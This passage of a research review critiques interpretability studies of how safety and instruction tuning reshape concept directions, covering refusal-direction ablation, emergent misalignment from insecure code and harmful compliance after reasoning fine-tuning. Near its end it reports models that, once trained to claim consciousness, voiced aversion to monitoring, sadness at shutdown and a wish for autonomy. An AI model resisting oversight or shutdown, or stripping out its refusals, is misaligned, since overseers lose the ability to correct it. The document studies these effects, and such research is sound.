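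Chopra then broke the activations into features with sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model. After training on refusals, the cosine between the original and new feature values was 0.71 at layer 22, although the activations had a cosine of 0.98. For a logical reasoning task, the feature cosine was 0.56. Part of the drop in feature cosine may come from the method, since the autoencoder fits the original model better than the tuned one and small changes can switch a feature on or off. The drop also does not measure how much behaviour changed.

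### Matching the format and subtracting controls

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much the chat template distorts such comparisons. The study used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. For each request, Nakamura calculated the change in the activation at the last token in four ways:

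- Naive: the tuned model with the template minus the base model with plain text.
- Template-matched: the tuned model with the template minus the base model with the same template.
- Template only: the tuned model with the template minus the tuned model with plain text.
- Difference-in-differences: the template-matched change on each harmful request minus the average template-matched change on the harmless questions.

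The naive comparison inflated the dimensionality of the change by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Nakamura counted how many directions it took to capture 95% of the change across the harmful requests. Matching the template reduced this number, averaged over layers, from about 46 to 12 in Llama, from 34 to 17 in Gemma and from 34 to 16 in Qwen.

Matching the template did not identify the direction that safety training affected. Nakamura compared the main direction of each change with the usual refusal direction, which is the tuned model's mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean on harmless ones. The absolute cosine was 0.18 to 0.37 for the naive change and 0.18 to 0.39 for the template-matched one. With difference-in-differences, it rose to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

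The last step, subtracting the change on harmless questions, removes any shift that harmful and harmless requests share. For example, suppose tuning shifts every activation by (10, 0) because the tuned model, unlike the base model, has learned to respond to the template. On harmful requests, tuning adds a further shift of (0, 3). The template-matched change on harmful requests is then (10, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.29 with the safety-related direction (0, 1). Subtracting the change on harmless questions, (10, 0), leaves (0, 3), which has a cosine of 1 with that direction.

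The improved agreement is partly a result of the arithmetic. Let t and b be the mean activations of the tuned and base models, with subscripts for harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference-in-differences is

(t_harmful − b_harmful) − (t_harmless − b_harmless) = (t_harmful − t_harmless) − (b_harmful − b_harmless)

The first bracket on the right is the refusal direction, and the second is the corresponding direction in the base model. If the two were equal in length and at right angles, their difference would have a cosine of 0.71 with the refusal direction. The figures of 0.50 to 0.86 therefore show that the subtraction removes the shared shift, but they do not show that it finds the refusal direction independently.

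Nakamura also found that removing the main directions of the template-matched change reduced refusal more than removing random directions did. In Llama, however, the direction with the second-largest share of the change had almost no effect, so the size of a change in the activations does not reliably predict its effect on behaviour.

We can apply the same subtraction to a functional link:

D = [T_tuned(A→B) − T_base(A→B)] − average of the same change over control pairs

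If transfer from caution to apology rises from 2 to 18 points, while transfer between control pairs rises from 1 to 7 on average, D is 16 − 6 = 10 points. This assumes that, without the suspected cause, transfer from caution to apology would have risen by 6 points, as it did on average between the control pairs. The assumption is more plausible if the control pairs include concepts that tuning is also likely to affect, such as politeness.

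Even perfect controls would not show which part of training linked caution to apology. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow a format, answer helpfully, adopt a character and refuse some requests, and any of these could have made the link.

### Following a link through training

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, show when a link grew. If safety examples created the link, transfer should be low until training includes those examples and rise afterwards, while transfer between control pairs stays flat. If most of the rise came earlier, the safety examples can account for only the rest.

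The researcher needs to track the link itself, because a direction can rotate a long way during training and still have its effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found directions for character traits very early in one model's pre-training. These early directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished model.

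In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) followed seven small language models through eight checkpoints each. They split the activations into components and looked for a small weighted selection of these that would preserve a chosen property. They then rebuilt the activations from that selection, put them back into the model, and tested it on new text.

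Preserving the activations took 73% of the available components by weight, while preserving the model's predictions took only 6.6%. Activations rebuilt from the smaller selection had an error almost as large as the total variance of the originals, but the model's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Most of the variation in the activations therefore mattered little for the predictions tested, although all of it can affect a cosine. If the cosine between two concept directions changes from one checkpoint to the next, the change may lie in directions the model hardly uses.

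In the three Pythia models, the selections disturbed the predictions more at later checkpoints, while in EuroBERT-210M they disturbed the predictions less. Because Bernas and colleagues studied only one training run per model, they cannot separate the effects of architecture, data and chance on this difference.

Despite its title, the study by Bernas and colleagues does not identify when any concept becomes sufficient, because it set no threshold for sufficiency and did not track individual components from one checkpoint to the next. To find when two concepts became linked, a researcher would have to follow the same pair throughout training and decide in advance how much transfer counts as a link.

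If a developer introduces two changes in the same training stage, such as safety examples and the chat template, their effects will appear at the same checkpoints, so we cannot use timing to tell them apart.

### Changing only the suspected cause

To isolate a cause, a researcher can train several models in the same way except for one ingredient. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, did this with image classifiers and artificial pictures called Elements, in which they controlled the colour, shape and texture of every object. They made three versions of the training data:

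1. Every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
2. Only triangles could be red, but triangles could have other colours.
3. All triangles were red, and nothing else was.

They trained a model on each version and took concept directions from the weights of simple classifiers. The cosine between the red and triangle directions showed no positive association in the first model and a small one in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the cosine between two separately trained directions for the same concept. Since the training sets otherwise matched, this is good evidence that an association in the data can make concept directions more similar.

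The images used to extract the directions could still account for part of the effect. The team contrasted each concept with random images like those in the model's training data. If the positive images also came from that data, every image used to extract red in the third version contained a triangle. Extracting the directions again from a balanced set that includes red squares and blue triangles would test this, as with the celebrity photographs.

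Nicolson and colleagues also found negative cosines between concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue. They suggest that the model has learned that the presence of one colour makes another less likely. But the extraction method can produce the same result. Suppose images of k equally common colours have mean activations of equal length at right angles to one another, and we contrast each colour with a random mixture of all of them. The cosine between any two colour directions is then

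−1 / (k − 1)

With three colours, that is −0.5.

The experiment also shows that cosine similarity between concept directions can make the result of a test of function misleading. For a class of pictures containing striped triangles, the team measured how often a small step along a concept's direction raised the model's score for the class. In the first model, only the directions for stripes and triangle raised it often. In the second, the direction for red did too, although colour was irrelevant to the class. The second model recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use redness. More likely, the direction for red contained some of the direction for triangle.

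That accuracy is not conclusive. Red objects were always triangles in the second version, so relying on redness would rarely have caused a mistake. Pictures of red striped squares would be a better test. If the model misidentified them as striped triangles, training would have created a functional link as well as a geometric one.

The Elements models are small image classifiers from 2024, but researchers have since applied the same logic to language models. In an experiment with fictitious characters, Hahm and colleagues trained models with and without the documents that paired two habits, and measured the habits in the models' answers.

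Another example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models on code with security flaws. When the training data presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, most of the general misbehaviour disappeared, so the cause seemed to be the implied intention rather than the code.

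Nadaf repeated this comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and measured the effect of the first weight update. The update from the insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions slightly more than the update from the course material did. The gap was about 7% of the effect common to both. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the course material. The initial gap did not lead to the expected difference in behaviour.

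Training runs can differ by chance because each depends on a random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. The number of runs therefore limits the evidence, however many prompts the researcher uses. With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so even if every run with the suspected ingredient has a stronger link than every run without it, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With four runs per condition, it is 1/70, or about 0.014.

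### A cosine measured before the training

If the geometry of a model shows how its concepts are linked, it might predict the side effects of later training. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tested this idea on models that became less safe after training on harmless reasoning problems. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and other subjects. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% for the 3B model and from 13% to 25% for the 7B model. The models' scores on reasoning tests changed little overall.

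Before the fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues extracted a safety direction, which points from compliance to refusal, and a reasoning direction, which points from incorrect to correct solutions. The whitened cosine between them was negative from layer 10 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 onwards in the larger one. It averaged about −0.13 in the layers where fine-tuning most changed the activations on harmful requests relative to harmless ones. They conclude that improving a model's reasoning moves it away from safe behaviour.

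The two directions may capture more than safety and reasoning. The correct solutions were reference texts, while the model wrote the incorrect ones, so the reasoning direction also contrasts other people's writing with the model's own. The refusals all had the same wording, which the safety direction may reflect. The whitening is also uncertain, because the team estimated the covariance from 600 activations. The smaller model has 2,048 dimensions, so at least 1,449 directions have an estimated variance of zero, and their weight depends on a constant the team added to make the calculation possible.

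A cosine of −0.13 also needs to be compared with the cosines for other pairs of concepts. Each layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers give similar results, and the consistent sign across layers is weaker evidence than it seems.

The most important comparison is with models that did not become less safe. Zhu and colleagues made five more training runs, none of which reduced safety while preserving reasoning. After training, Qwen2.5-14B (in two runs), Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests, although Gemma and Ministral scored lower on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. But the team reports the cosine only for the 3B and 7B Qwen models, which became less safe as expected.

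Without the other cosines, we cannot tell whether a negative value predicts a loss of safety. If the 14B model's cosine was also about −0.13, the same geometry led to a loss in some models and not in others. If that cosine was near zero or positive, it would support the proposed explanation.

In the remaining run, the team trained the 3B model on a different collection of mathematical solutions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 2.7 percentage points instead of 10.3, and reasoning scores fell. Both runs started from the same weights and therefore the same cosine, so the starting cosine cannot explain why the two datasets had different effects.

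The format of the answers may explain more. Training on the main dataset taught the 3B and 7B models to write a long passage of reasoning before answering. They did this for 46% and 60% of harmful requests, respectively. About 40% of the answers with such a passage were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of those without one. The 14B model almost never wrote such passages after the same training, and the second collection of mathematical solutions did not mark its reasoning in this way.

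Zhu and colleagues also measured displacement, which is how far fine-tuning moved the activations along the safety direction. In the 7B model, displacement was negative in every layer they examined, as their account predicts, and averaged −7.08. In the 3B model, it was positive in some layers and negative in others, averaging −0.013, although that model lost nearly as much safety as the 7B model.

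Among prompts whose harmfulness score changed, the rank correlation between displacement and the change in score was 0.48 in the 3B model and 0.28 in the 7B model. The team interprets this to mean that larger shifts away from safety caused more harm. But they define such shifts as negative, so if they are right, displacement should correlate negatively with increases in harmfulness. The positive correlations support their interpretation only if they calculated the change as the old score minus the new one.

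The strongest evidence comes from an intervention during training. Zhu and colleagues penalized the squared displacement along the safety direction, which discourages movement either way. With the penalty, the 3B model complied with 10.0% of harmful requests, the same as before fine-tuning, and the 7B model complied with 11.3%. Most reasoning scores stayed close to those of the starting models.

This suggests that movement along the safety direction contributes to the loss, but it doesn't test whether the cosine between the two directions matters. The penalty does not involve the reasoning direction, so it could work equally well if the two were at right angles. Penalising movement along random directions would show whether the effect is specific to the safety direction.

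The penalty also worked differently in the two models. The 3B model wrote reasoning passages for every harmful request, but only 10% of those answers were harmful. The 7B model's passages were followed by harmful answers about as often as before, but it wrote them for only 18% of requests.

Repeating the runs with several seeds would also help. As the penalty strength in the 3B model increased from 0.01 to 5, the harmful compliance rates were 7.7%, 10.3%, 18.0%, 10.0%, 9.3% and 13.3%. Re-scoring the same answers changed such rates by at most 1.3 points, so the scoring does not explain the irregular pattern. Since each rate comes from a single training run, chance differences between runs may be almost as large as the loss of safety that the penalty is meant to prevent.

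### Fine-tuning that draws on an existing structure

Geometry has tracked the effects of fine-tuning better in emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues compared models trained on different kinds of narrow bad advice. Nadaf reports that the directions separating misaligned from normal behaviour had cosines above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two models with different training eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment, so the geometrically similar directions also had a similar function.

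All of these models started from the same instruction-tuned model, so the similarity may come from existing structure. Persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, make this plausible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that projecting the activation at the end of a prompt onto a persona vector predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its answer. But this relates one trait to its own direction and is not evidence of a link between two traits.

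Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference between the activations reflected the supposed speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in each of four subject areas, including medicine and code.

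The sets of persona directions from different areas overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would, scoring 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. But directions for writing style, found in the same way, scored 0.80, so a comparison with chance alone would have made the persona result look more distinctive than it was. The overlap between the shared persona directions and the shared style directions was only 0.18, so the persona directions were mostly separate from style.

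Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona directions from its activations. None of its answers to a wide range of questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% when nothing was removed and 27.5% when random directions were removed. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The bad advice therefore seems to have spread through a structure that already connected advice in one area with behaviour in others before the fine-tuning. Nadaf did not extract the directions from the base model, so it remains unclear whether pre-training or instruction tuning created this structure.

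With the persona directions removed during fine-tuning, the model also failed to learn to give the narrow bad advice, so the result is less specific than the figures suggest. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing a reckless character at all, in which case it had learned no narrow behavior that could generalize. Removing the directions after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by only about a third.

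A researcher can also find what fine-tuning changed by putting parts of the original model back into the tuned one. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) did this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each version, they identified the five attention heads that moved activations furthest along a misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all three versions.

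They then replaced the output of the five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replacement undoes only changes made by fine-tuning, so the drop shows that changes affecting those heads contributed to the misalignment. Some of these changes may have occurred in earlier layers, but the replacement would have undone those only if they reached the heads through the heads' inputs. The test used nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Much of the misalignment in the medical model remained after the replacement.

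The same method could test a link between two concepts. If restoring a few specific components from the original model removes the transfer from A to B, but restoring random components does not, training strengthened the link at least partly through those specific components. If restoring every component that training changed leaves the transfer intact, the link was already present in the original model.

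## Did safety training tie the attribution of minds to refusal?

Kim and colleagues claim that safety training put a model's attribution of minds in opposition to its refusal of harmful requests. They support this with geometry and interventions in two papers from 2026. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, March 2026) reported that safety training makes models attribute less mind to themselves and to non-human things. It found no loss in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. The second paper, in July, added surveys of beliefs and values and a direction for the model's own consciousness.

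The evidence shows that the directions moved apart in one model and makes a functional link plausible, but it does not establish that safety training created that link.

### How the team built the directions

The geometric analysis compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024. At each of its 32 layers, Kim and colleagues calculated four differences in means:

| Direction | Positive examples | Negative examples |
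|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusals of 260 harmful requests | Agreement to the same requests |
| Mind attribution | Statements that an animal, object or chatbot has a mental property | Statements that it does not |
| Own consciousness | Answers in which an AI affirms that it is conscious | Answers in which it denies this |
| Theory of mind | Correct judgments about what story characters think | Incorrect judgments |

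The mind-attribution statements come from 18 questions, such as whether a cheetah experiences emotions or a car has free will. Fifteen of the questions are from a psychological questionnaire about how much people attribute minds to non-human things. The consciousness direction uses 2,472 examples from a dataset by Chua and colleagues. For the other three directions, the contrasting answers both end in "It is because", so their last token is the same.

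The team calculated the cosine between the safety direction and each of the others, and subtracted the base model's value from the tuned model's. They did the same for two control concepts. The subject-matched control keeps the animals and objects but replaces mental properties with physical or functional ones, such as a robot's durability. The general-topic control, which appears only in the March paper, changes the subjects too.

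| Concept | Mean change in cosine with safety | p |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution | −0.173 | < .001 |
| Own consciousness | −0.096 | < .001 |
| Theory of mind | +0.001 | .956 |
| Subject-matched control | +0.036 | .228 |
| General-topic control | +0.117 | .007 |

The appendix to the July paper gives slightly smaller changes for the first two concepts, −0.167 and −0.082.

The average angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions was 100 degrees in the base model and 110 degrees after safety training, so the cosine went from about −0.17 to −0.34. About half of the final opposition was therefore present before safety training.

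The averages also hide differences between layers. Kim and colleagues report that in the last layer, the angle between safety and mind attribution widened from 97 to 122 degrees, so the cosine fell by about 0.41. The angle between safety and theory of mind narrowed from 85 to 77 degrees, so the cosine rose by about 0.14. That rise is nearly as large as the average change for mind attribution, but changes in other layers cancelled it out.

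### What the interventions did

For the behavioural experiments, Kim and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They either removed a refusal direction from the activations or steered along the consciousness direction. The models then rated, from 0 to 10, how much mind various things have. The last column gives the average ratings of 500 people in the United States, who did not rate humans.

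| Rated subject | Unchanged models | Refusal direction removed | Steered towards consciousness | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Oceans, trees and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

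Both interventions raised every rating significantly except the one for humans. They also strengthened belief in God and in supernatural things.

Removing the refusal direction left theory of mind intact, with changes of −1.4 and +0.2 percentage points on two tests. But steering towards consciousness lowered accuracy on one of the tests, HI-ToM, by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 10.1) from a baseline of 40.5%. The abstract of the July paper nevertheless describes theory of mind as unimpaired.

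### What the design does well

Many studies of concept directions compare two cosines in a single finished model. Kim and colleagues compared the model before and after tuning, so they could see that part of the opposition was new. They also tested whether the geometry matched behaviour, and the interventions changed ratings in the direction expected from the geometry.

If the safety direction had merely moved away from talk of robots and animals, the subject-matched control would have moved as well. Shared negation could also make the two directions look opposed, since refusals contain "can't" and denials of mind contain "don't". But if the control examples also affirm and deny, negation alone should have shifted the control by a similar amount.

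Theory of mind is a weaker comparison in this respect. The correct answer is "yes" for true statements and "no" for false ones, so polarity largely cancels out of the theory-of-mind direction. We would expect that direction's average shift of zero even if polarity caused the shift in mind attribution.

### Refusal is not the same as harm

Each harmful request appears on both sides of the safety contrast, once with a refusal and once with agreement. The subtraction therefore cancels the request's harmfulness and leaves the difference between refusing and agreeing. As a result, the cosines cannot support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that safety training binds mind attribution to the model's "representation of harm".

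The behavioural experiments removed a different direction from the one in the geometric comparison, though both are called "safety". The removed direction contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, so the difference in harmfulness does not cancel out.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they examined harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

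Zhao and colleagues then steered models while asking them whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. A later method, *HARC* (2026), also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable and trains models to couple them.

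These results partly reconcile the two safety directions used by Kim and colleagues. They computed the direction they removed by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, but they used activations at tokens after the end of the request, which mostly reflect refusal. That direction is therefore probably closer to refusal than the contrast suggests. The cosine between the two directions would show how close, and repeating the behavioural experiment with the direction from the geometric analysis would connect the study's behavioural and geometric results.

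But if the removed direction mostly represents refusal, removing it may affect any negative answer. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of its authors explained that the direction seems to directly produce words of refusal, which can include a plain "No". Removing it could then raise ratings of mind by making the model less likely to deny things in general.

### Truth as a rival explanation

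The mind-attribution examples also differ from the published control examples in that the affirmative answer is often false in the former but true in the latter. Most people would deny that a television set has emotions or that a mountain has free will, but robots have durability and speed helps a cheetah survive.

Suppose tuning raises the cosine between the safety direction and a truth direction from 0 to 0.2. If the mind-attribution direction has a cosine of −0.5 with truth and the control direction has a cosine of 0.5, their cosines with safety change by 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.1. Mind attribution would move away from safety and the control would move towards it, as they did in the actual results, even though neither minds nor harm played a part in this example.

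The theory-of-mind result counts against this explanation, because correct judgments should also have moved towards safety, and on average they did not. But models may represent truths about a character's thoughts differently from truths about objects. A better test would add true statements about minds, such as that humans have emotions, and false statements about physical properties, such as that a mountain is lighter than a feather. If Kim and colleagues are right, the shift should depend on whether a statement attributes a mind, not on whether it is true.

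### Thirty-two layers are not 32 samples

The p-values for the geometry come from t-tests that treat the 32 layers as independent. They are not, because neighbouring layers share a residual stream and give similar results. If neighbouring layers have a correlation of ρ that fades steadily with distance, n layers carry about as much information as

n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones, and the t-statistic shrinks by a factor of √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)). Applying this to the published t-statistics gives:

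| Correlation between neighbouring layers | Effective number of layers | t, mind attribution | t, own consciousness | t, general-topic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | −7.5 | −14.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | −4.3 | −8.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | −2.5 | −4.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | −1.7 | −3.2 | 0.7 |

If the correlation between layers is 0.5, the shift in mind attribution is still significant (p ≈ 0.002). At 0.8, p rises to about 0.1, and at 0.9, fewer than two effective layers remain, too few for any test. The true correlation can be estimated from the cosines at each layer, and it is probably high because of how the residual stream is structured.

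The same correction applies to the general-topic control, whose shift is no longer significant even at 0.5, so we can't be sure the control really moved. If it did, tuning can shift a concept unrelated to minds by two thirds as much as it shifted mind attribution. Otherwise, the test that gave the control a p-value of .007 is unreliable, and the main result comes from the same test.

Even if the 32 layers were independent, they would all come from one pair of models. They could show that the average shift in Llama-3-8B is not zero, but not that safety training generally has this effect. Kim and colleagues explain that they lacked the base versions of the Gemma models, but Nakamura used the base version of Gemma 2 9B in the study of chat templates, so the comparison is possible for that model.

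We can instead treat concepts as the sample and ask whether mind attribution's cosine with safety changed unusually much compared with the others. The cosines for theory of mind and the two controls changed by 0.001, 0.036 and 0.117 (mean 0.051, standard deviation 0.059). Mind attribution's change of −0.173 is well below all three. But a t-test of one new value against three others gives a p-value of about 0.08, because three concepts are too few to estimate well how much cosines with safety normally change. Fifty comparison concepts would settle the question with little extra work.

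Sampling noise is a less likely explanation. If tuning had only made the safety direction more reliable, all of that direction's cosines would have grown by the same factor. The cosine with mind attribution doubled, but the cosine with theory of mind stayed at about 0.07 instead of rising to 0.14. Changes in the reliability of the other directions could still have contributed. The team could check this by extracting each direction from separate halves of the examples.

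### Most of the behavioural effect comes from one model

The average rise in self-attributed mind, from 2.17 to 4.77, combines three very different results. Averaging the five traits that Kim and colleagues report for each model (agency, consciousness, sentience, personhood and soul) gives these figures:

| Model | Unchanged | Refusal direction removed | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
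| Gemma 2 2B | 1.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Gemma 2 2B accounts for about three quarters of the total rise. Gemma 2 9B's rating of itself as conscious went from 0.00 to 0.15, which is still a firm denial, and most of its increase was in its ratings of itself as an agent. The geometric result comes from Llama. Its ratings changed fairly little, and safety training had not suppressed its self-attribution very much.

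The effect also appears in the larger models. When Kim and colleagues had the models reason before answering, self-attribution rose by 1.3 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma 2 2B and 1.8 in Gemma 2 9B. But the study measured geometry in one model and found the largest behavioural effect in another, so it can't show that the geometry and the behaviour are related. To show that, a study would have to find that the size of the geometric shift predicts the size of the behavioural change across many models.

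For consciousness steering, Kim and colleagues chose the layer and strength by keeping only settings that raised self-attributed consciousness by 2 to 7 points, then favouring those with the largest effect. This guaranteed a large rise in the model's ratings of itself. The ratings of animals and objects are better evidence because they were not used in the selection.

Those ratings suggest that steering had a very broad effect. Before steering, average ratings ranged from 1.88 for technology to 7.00 for humans. Afterwards, all were between 6.82 and 7.54, and the models rated cars and television sets as having nearly as much mind as people. Steering brought the ratings of animals closer to those of human respondents but moved the ratings of chatbots, technology and natural things much further away. Belief in all 13 supernatural things, including werewolves and the Loch Ness monster, also rose.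 A link between attributing consciousness to themselves and attributing minds to other things could explain the models' responses, but so could a general tendency to agree.

### The missing controls

Neither paper reports the effect of removing or adding a random direction. The geometric analysis includes placebo concepts, but the behavioural experiments include no placebo questions, such as how edible a television set is, rated on the same scale. Without them, we can't tell a change in the model's beliefs about minds from a change in how it uses the scale.

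Related experiments show that the concern is realistic. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, supplied models with the opening words of harmful answers and later asked the models whether they had meant what they said. The models disowned these answers more often than their ordinary ones. Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated the difference, but removing a random direction also reduced it in most cases.

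Steering can also make a model agree indiscriminately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Godet in which steering made a model more likely to say "yes" both when asked about its internal states and when asked questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3.

Testing a random direction would be just as informative for the survey results. Kim and colleagues found that both interventions brought the models' answers on religion, values and feelings closer to those of the American public. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when a model is confident in an answer that many people reject. If 70% of people answer "yes" and a model gives "yes" a probability of 2%, the divergence is 2.13. A disturbance that moved the model's probability to 50% would reduce the divergence to 0.08 without giving the model any human belief.

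Loss of confidence can't explain everything, though. It would pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, but removing the refusal direction moved Gemma 2 2B's ratings from well below the middle to well above it.

### Better evidence for a functional link

The strongest support for a link between refusal and self-reports comes from a different experiment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* steered models along the direction for a word, such as "bread", and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8%. False detections, when there was no steering, rose only from 0% to 7.3%, so the model had not simply become more agreeable.

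They repeated the experiment in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and added a control that Kim and colleagues lacked, which was to remove a random direction of matched size. Removing the refusal direction made the models better at telling whether they were being steered, while removing a random direction mostly did not. This makes it more plausible that refusal also suppresses a model's claims about its own mind, but it doesn't show that refusal suppresses beliefs about the minds of animals or oceans.

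One would not have predicted this result from the geometry. The direction that best separated detected words from undetected ones had a cosine of only −0.09 with refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a compliant persona strongly affected refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, although the cosine between the two directions was only −0.18. A cosine of −0.34 between safety and mind attribution is therefore compatible with a strong functional link, a weak one or none.

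Kim and colleagues also did not test the reverse effect. If the link runs both ways, steering towards consciousness should make the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The team already had the steered models and the harmful requests, so this experiment would be easy to add.

Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that self-attributed consciousness is a causal mediator, even though removing the refusal direction and steering towards consciousness have similar effects. Safety training might suppress both claims of consciousness and belief in animal minds without one causing the other. They could test for mediation by removing the refusal direction while holding the consciousness component at its original value. If ratings of animals still rose by the same amount, the effect would not pass through that component.

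### Was it safety training, and was it unintended?

Instruction tuning includes much besides safety training, and even a difference-in-differences with good control concepts can't show which part of it changed the cosines.

Removing the refusal direction does not solve this problem, because it changes the finished model without undoing its training. Kim and colleagues nevertheless treat the resulting model as a stand-in for one without safety training. They also did not remove the same direction from a base model. If doing so raised the base model's ratings of animal minds by a similar amount, the link would have come from pre-training.

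Other evidence suggests that post-training does change how models describe themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B produced false reports of an injected thought in 42.3% of trials where none had been injected. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, such false reports remained common after supervised fine-tuning on example answers but nearly disappeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers.

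Safety examples were not essential to that change. When the researchers repeated the preference training without them, the gap between correct and false detections was 11.5 percentage points, compared with 14.4 with all the data. Training on safety examples alone produced a gap of only 3.8 points. The experiment tested whether the model could detect steering, not whether it attributed minds, but it shows that preference data without safety examples can change a model's reports about its internal states.

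Kim and colleagues also claim that training against malicious use unintentionally suppressed mind attribution. To support this, they had a language model classify the 260 harmful requests they had used to extract the refusal direction. It labeled 89.2% of them as malicious use and gave 97.7% the lowest score for treating AI as human-like.

This shows that the researchers' own requests had little to do with minds, so the topic of the requests did not create the link. But the researchers chose them from public test sets, not from the data that Meta and Google used to train the models, so we can't infer from these requests what the developers intended.

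Some developers have deliberately discouraged models from claiming an inner life. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) cites rules that Glaese and colleagues wrote for an AI system in 2022, including one against claiming to have feelings, preferences or opinions. If the training data for Llama and Gemma contained denials of this kind, the lower self-ratings were intended. The effect on animals and oceans could still have been accidental, but it would have spread from those denials, not from refusals of harmful requests.

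### Tests by training

A more direct approach is to train a model to claim consciousness and see what else changes, as Chua and colleagues (2026) did in *The Consciousness Cluster*. According to Ishikawa and colleagues, the trained models expressed aversion to having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy. They also claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these preferences appeared in the training examples. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

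This shows that self-attributed consciousness has functional links to other attitudes in those models. The models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the result does not show which earlier stage of training created the links. They remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, but the claim by Kim and colleagues is about how often models refuse harmful requests, which was not measured by those tasks.

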